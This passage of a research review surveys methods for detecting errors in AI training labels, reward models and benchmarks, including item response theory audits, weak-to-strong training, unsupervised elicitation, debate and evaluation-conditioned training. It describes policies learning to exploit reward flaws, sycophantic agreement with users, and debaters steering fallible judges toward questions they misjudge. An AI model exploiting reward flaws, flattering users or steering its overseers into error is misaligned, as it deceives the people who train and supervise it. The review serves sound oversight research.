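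More recent work uses the disagreements of many models at once. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 test questions, mostly comparisons between responses and multiple-choice problems. They describe the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ gives the answer in the key as

$$c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

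where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The probability starts near $c$ for very weak models and approaches $d$ for very strong ones. On a sound question, $d$ should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models should avoid its answer, so $d$ should be close to 0. Land and Bikel fit the curve both ways and flag a question when $d = 0$ explains the answers better.

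The method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it didn't flag. These percentages imply that it found roughly 700 faulty questions and missed roughly 500. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. In one of them, the preferred response claimed that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

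GPT-5.4 reached these verdicts by weighing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key as an error, or miss the error when the key contains the same mistake. The method takes little extra work when the models' answers are already on file, but it is best suited to finding errors that good models no longer make.

Labels that people have confirmed to be wrong can help show whether a model has learned the task or the labels themselves, because a model that has learned the task should disagree with them. On the comparison questions that Land and Bikel flagged, one highly ranked reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, but its answers alone can't show which happened.

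### Finding out what a reward model rewards

Preferences between answers often have no key to compare with, but a developer can still find out which features of an answer win. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for 19 features such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the scores of a public reward model to

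$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_{\tau}\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is a baseline for the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points that go with a feature when the others stay the same.

Harmlessness raised the reward model's score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the model, which had not trained on this data set, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. So training had mostly moved the scores toward what its designers wanted, although the reward model still gave higher scores for style.

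The reward model also contradicted the human choice in 26% of the pairs. Some of those human choices may have been mistakes. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. However, this may be because language models share tastes that people don't have. Revel and colleagues also tried breaking an association by having another model rewrite a sample of the responses in a different style with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with people dropped from 74% to 71%.

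This audit can find only the features on its list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, subtract one response's list from the other's, and train a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model looks at examples and puts a name to each feature, and the researchers keep only the names that also fit new examples. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. These are some of the results from the seven data sets they examined:

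| Source of the choices | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The last row shows why someone has to read the examples. Three quarters of those annotators described themselves as politically center or left, and they apparently disliked the remarks on sustainability for being irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. The penalty for uncertainty could similarly teach a model to sound sure when it should express uncertainty.

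A finding like this can lead directly to a repair. A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes chose the safe response on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. After Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly penalized refusals, the model chose correctly 46.2% of the time and did about as well as before on everything else. They had to decide for themselves that refusing was the better response to those requests, because the data couldn't establish it.

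The features accounted for about two thirds of a full reward model's ability to predict choices. The results are correlations, so a feature may only accompany what people care about. A more serious limit for questions of fact is that the researchers left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics, partly because their numerical summaries of a text are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. The audit could therefore show that raters like confident answers, but not that they like a particular answer, such as "Philadelphia".

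### Auditing again after training

All of these audits describe the model's answers at the time of the audit, and training against a reward changes those answers. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a base policy's answers exploits a flaw in the reward, and that these answers score five points higher than the rest. An audit of 300 answers has a 74% chance of including none of them. Training at $\beta = 2$ multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so they then make up 96% of the output. The first answer checked after training will probably reveal the flaw, but the model will already have learned to exploit it.

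Best-of-N selection can give an earlier warning. If the model generates 1,000 answers to a question, the highest-scoring one will exploit the flaw 63% of the time. Checking the top answer to each of ten questions would miss the flaw about once in 20,000 audits. This takes 10,000 answers from the model but only ten checks by a person. The calculation assumes that the flaw exists on every question and that the base policy sometimes exploits it, and neither is certain.

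For that reason, developers also need to check the model's answers against independent answers at intervals during training. The verifier or reward model in use can't do this check, because it would accept the same wrong answers again. Error rates measured at the start can't replace these checks either, since they didn't predict which models would collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

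The training data can change as the model's answers change. In a variant of their mathematics experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the model's own answers help decide, every 500 steps, which problems would have the false solution. Accuracy on those problems fell from 31% to 13% over 1,500 steps, and an audit of the initial data would not have described the mixture the model was later learning from. The data also needs a new audit after a repair, because repairs can make things worse, as Egashira and colleagues' narrower near-miss rule did.

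## Can errors be found when nobody can check the answer?

Suppose three experts estimate something nobody can measure, and answer 12, 13 and 17. If the true value is 14, their errors are −2, −1 and +3. If it is 10, their errors are +2, +3 and +7. The answers show how much the experts disagree, but not how much error they share. Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that all the labels stay the same if the true value shifts by any amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

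More unlabeled data can't help, just as more reports of coin flips can't show whether the coin or the reporter is biased. A method for finding errors in this situation therefore needs an extra assumption about what the errors are like. If that assumption is false, the method will usually fail without warning.

### Judging the judges by their agreement

If judges err independently, their agreement can show which of them are reliable. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses this idea to decide how much weight to give each language model in a group, without using any known correct answers. It adapts a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

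Three judges of yes-or-no questions are enough to show how this can work. If judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, let $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Two independent judges agree with probability $(1 + c_i c_j)/2$, so their agreement rate reveals the product $m_{ij} = c_i c_j$. The three products then give each judge's accuracy, for example

$$c_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

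Suppose three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first and second agree in 74% of cases, the first and third in 66%, and the second and third in 62%. From these rates, the formula correctly gives 90% for the first judge. But judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates, so agreement alone can't separate good judges from bad ones, and the method has to assume that the judges are mostly right.

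Shared errors distort the estimates more. Suppose the first judge is still right 90% of the time, but the other two always agree with each other and are right 70% of the time. The formula then rates the first judge as 66% accurate and the other two as 100% accurate. Language models share many of their mistakes, so a few similar models could make a better one look unreliable.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

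To correct the Philadelphia mistake, Prelec, Seung and McCoy ask each person whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of the others will say yes. The *surprisingly popular* answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average. If 65% say yes but the average prediction is 75%, then "no" has 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method selects "no".

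The method works because people who know Harrisburg is the capital tend to know that many others don't, while people who believe it's Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement. Suppose everyone understands that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual yes vote is 65%. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 65%, so the average prediction is higher than the actual vote unless everyone is certain of the right answer.

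Bayes' theorem reproduces the figures above if people start out giving Philadelphia a 44% chance of being the capital. Those who vote yes then raise that to 52% and predict that 78% of people will vote yes, while those who vote no lower it to 18% and predict 70%. The average prediction is about 75%. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would vote yes, which is more than anyone predicted, and the method would correctly choose "yes".

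*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) compares the method with a fuller statistical model on 490 questions. The two mostly gave the same answers (a kappa of 0.9). The fuller model had a lower average squared error because it gives a probability instead of only an answer.

The method fails when people's predictions are poor. If the average prediction in the Pennsylvania example were 60% instead of 75%, Philadelphia would be the surprisingly popular answer. A false rumor could also win if 10% of people believed it but most people expected only 5% to believe it. The method also can't find a correct answer that nobody in the group knows.

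A few researchers have tried similar ideas with language models. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) defined a version for the text of a single model and tested it on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Choosing surprisingly likely answers improved accuracy on *TruthfulQA* by up to 24 percentage points, though in some cases these answers were less accurate than ordinary ones. This is encouraging as a way to avoid popular misconceptions, but both models are very old.

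In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models from different companies marked student work. One of the four methods for combining their marks used each model's predictions of the others' judgments. The paper describes this part as exploratory because it departs from the original method. A panel of three is also very small for this purpose, since the number of yes votes on a yes-or-no question can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

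### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A model can sometimes do better than the labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to study how people might supervise a system that knows more than they do. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the larger model had achieved:

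$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In a test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on the supervisor's labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. Training on the supervisor's labels thus closed 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained student (7.6 of 18.3 points).

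On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the comparisons that OpenAI uses to train reward models for ChatGPT.

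The method assumes that the student has already learned more than its supervisor and that correct answers are easier for it to fit than the supervisor's mistakes. To test the second assumption, Burns and colleagues made equally accurate sets of labels with different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they set up the task so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, it hardly improved on them.

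In the most extreme version, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with roughly 20% on the original tasks. With the reward for confidence, they recovered about 5%, compared with roughly 80%. These prompts look just like the ones researchers use to test for sycophancy, so raters who favor agreement might be among the worst supervisors for this method.

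Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models. Their students may never have learned what would help them imitate a small model, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. The students had also read a great deal of human text about the tasks, and knowledge that goes beyond anything people have written might be harder to draw out.

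Later work examines systematic errors more closely. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a simplified setting, that if the original model and the weak labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the truth, however much data there is. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where the supervisor and the data both contain misleading associations, like the link between X-ray technique and heart disease. It identifies when the student still improves on its supervisor, proposes a remedy for when it doesn't, and reports experiments on ten pairs of models.

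Li and Cai explain why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In another example, two cases differ only in what the correct answers are, so a developer without those answers couldn't tell them apart. Training on the supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. The proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, but they make the wide variation in Burns and colleagues' results less surprising.

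### Looking for labels that fit together

A developer could also ignore weak labels and let a model work out its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of true-or-false labels that makes the most sense to a pretrained model as a whole. They score a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I$$

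where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second lowers the score if, for instance, two different answers to one question are both marked true.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the label, but less often as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

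The results were surprisingly good. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Labels from the search | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Is this answer from *TruthfulQA* true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choices) |
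| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the labels from the search were better than ordinary raters could have supplied. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model based on such labels. On average it scored as well as a version based on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But these scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show that the answers were more often correct.

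The method assumes that the model already has the relevant concept and that this concept stands out. To show what happens when these assumptions fail, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model had no way to learn of the preference and did no better than chance.

A set of false statements could also get a high score if the statements predict one another well. The *TruthfulQA* result suggests that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, truth stood out more than popular belief on those questions, but Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had seen the questions in training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work, treating them as a search for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model.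 That probability is a good guide if the model is close to the process that produced the data. By the same reasoning, the search will tend to keep any mistake to which the model assigns a high probability.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on Wen and colleagues' method, argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. They tested a range of related techniques, including a substitute for the full search that needs less computation, on data in which something other than truth stands out. When they added a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

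Researchers tested whether the techniques could tell which political statements were factually correct. Nearly every technique produced answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The techniques also assigned about as much confidence to answers about political value judgments as to answers about mathematics, although value judgments have no correct answer of that kind.

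Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct labels. Such methods would be most useful where nobody has these labels, and there the failures would go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues didn't test the full search or any method that fine-tunes the model, so Wen and colleagues' version might hold up better. But the search rewards any consistent pattern that the model can predict, including political leaning.

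### Debate before a fallible judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that a person can judge a dispute about one step of an argument even if the whole argument is too long to check. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists debate among the methods that have performed as well as training on correct answers. But debate may fail if people consistently misjudge certain kinds of steps.

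In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a rule to deal with this. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, and replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes when the judge is asked one of them.

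If both debaters are perfectly capable, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds whatever errors occur on a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. An argument that depends on one human judgment would normally lose, but one that reaches the same conclusion by several independent routes might win.

Judges' error rate depends on which questions they are asked. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, and the debaters learn to make half of the debate about that 1%. The judges would then be wrong half the time. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that judges answer nearly all of them correctly.

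A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. The questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny share of all possible questions, so if Bob chooses his set after hearing the topic, he can overrule every relevant answer. Alice then couldn't establish even a true claim unless she could prove it without the judge. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers. The reply suggested comparing judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second suggestion would set $\varepsilon$ by how large it can be while the method stays useful, rather than by how often judges are wrong.

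The rule is a theoretical proposal, and nobody has shown that it works with real debaters, who can't consider every possible set of errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimization will concentrate AI systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which would make the assumption that judges seldom err especially doubtful.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also objects that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose ten arguments each favor a conclusion by three to one. Together they favor it by about 59,000 to one if they are independent, but perhaps by only three to one if they all rest on the same measurement. A judge who assessed each argument separately could be right about all ten and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

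### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

Developers sometimes know how their feedback goes wrong but lack the resources to correct it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose adding to each training prompt a description of how its evaluator judges, such as how easily a user's opinion sways the evaluator. When people use the model, the prompt instead describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. The researchers hope the model will learn how answers should change with the evaluator and extend that pattern to the ideal one.

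One of their two experiments concerns sycophancy. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

In training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. In the test, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%. The researchers also trained one model without descriptions and another with descriptions that they had shuffled so that they no longer matched the rewards. The figures are averages over nine runs:

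| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Users were wrong about half the time, and the first column seems to be a share of all answers. If so, the untrained model agreed with nearly every mistake. Correct descriptions helped a lot in six of the nine runs, but in the other three the model stayed sycophantic.

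The feedback in this experiment favored the truth half the time, because correcting a mistaken user got a higher reward than agreeing whenever $s$ was below 1. Averaged over all evaluators, the two responses got the same reward, so a model without descriptions had no reason to prefer either. With descriptions, a model could tell which rewards favored the truth. That is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to correct users from evaluators who all preferred agreement.

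The other experiment comes closer to that situation. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for an unbiased one. They gave the model matching requests from opposite political sides. When trained with descriptions, it treated both sides evenly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model did so 82.0% of the time, although it refused more often. The descriptions therefore prevented just under half of the drop caused by training on the biased texts. Treating both sides evenly doesn't mean the answers are true, however. The researchers also treat the result only as a sign of the direction of the effect, because Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and a related model had written the training texts.

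This approach assumes that developers can describe their evaluators' errors. Harris and colleagues argue that describing how feedback goes wrong is easier than giving correct feedback. This seems true of sycophancy, which developers know about, but not of misconceptions they share with their raters. The model might also take the description of an ideal evaluator to mean the real people who trained it, and keep trying to please them. The researchers think it would take the description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain.

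### What each method would miss

| Method | What it assumes about the errors | Errors that would pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability from agreement | Judges err independently and are mostly right | Mistakes that several judges share |
| Surprisingly popular answer | People who know better expect to be outnumbered, and predictions are good | Misconceptions that nobody in the group has seen through, and false beliefs that are more common than people expect |
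| Weak-to-strong training | The student finds them harder to fit than the truth | Simple, predictable mistakes |
| Most consistent labels | They fit together less well than the truth does | Coherent falsehoods, and labels that follow another prominent feature |
| Debate with Irving's rule | They affect only a small share of the questions in the debate | Mistakes on questions toward which the debaters steer the judge |
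| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | Developers can describe them | Mistakes that nobody has noticed |

A misconception that raters, developers and the model all share could pass all of these tests. Combining methods might still catch errors that only some of the methods miss. Canavan and colleagues tried pooling the outputs of 128 or 256 simple probes, and also tried combining a search for consistent answers with training on an easier task that had correct labels. Both approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

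Correct answers to easier questions were more useful in one test, telling safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method got above 75%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the same approach did so only 67% of the time.

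A few correct answers to the hard questions can help more than any amount of unlabeled data. In Li and Cai's setting, choosing how much to trust each of $m$ supervisors depends on at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, however complicated the student is. With four supervisors, a developer would need only enough checked answers to estimate three numbers. A single accurate measurement would show whether the three experts who answered 12, 13 and 17 were all too high.
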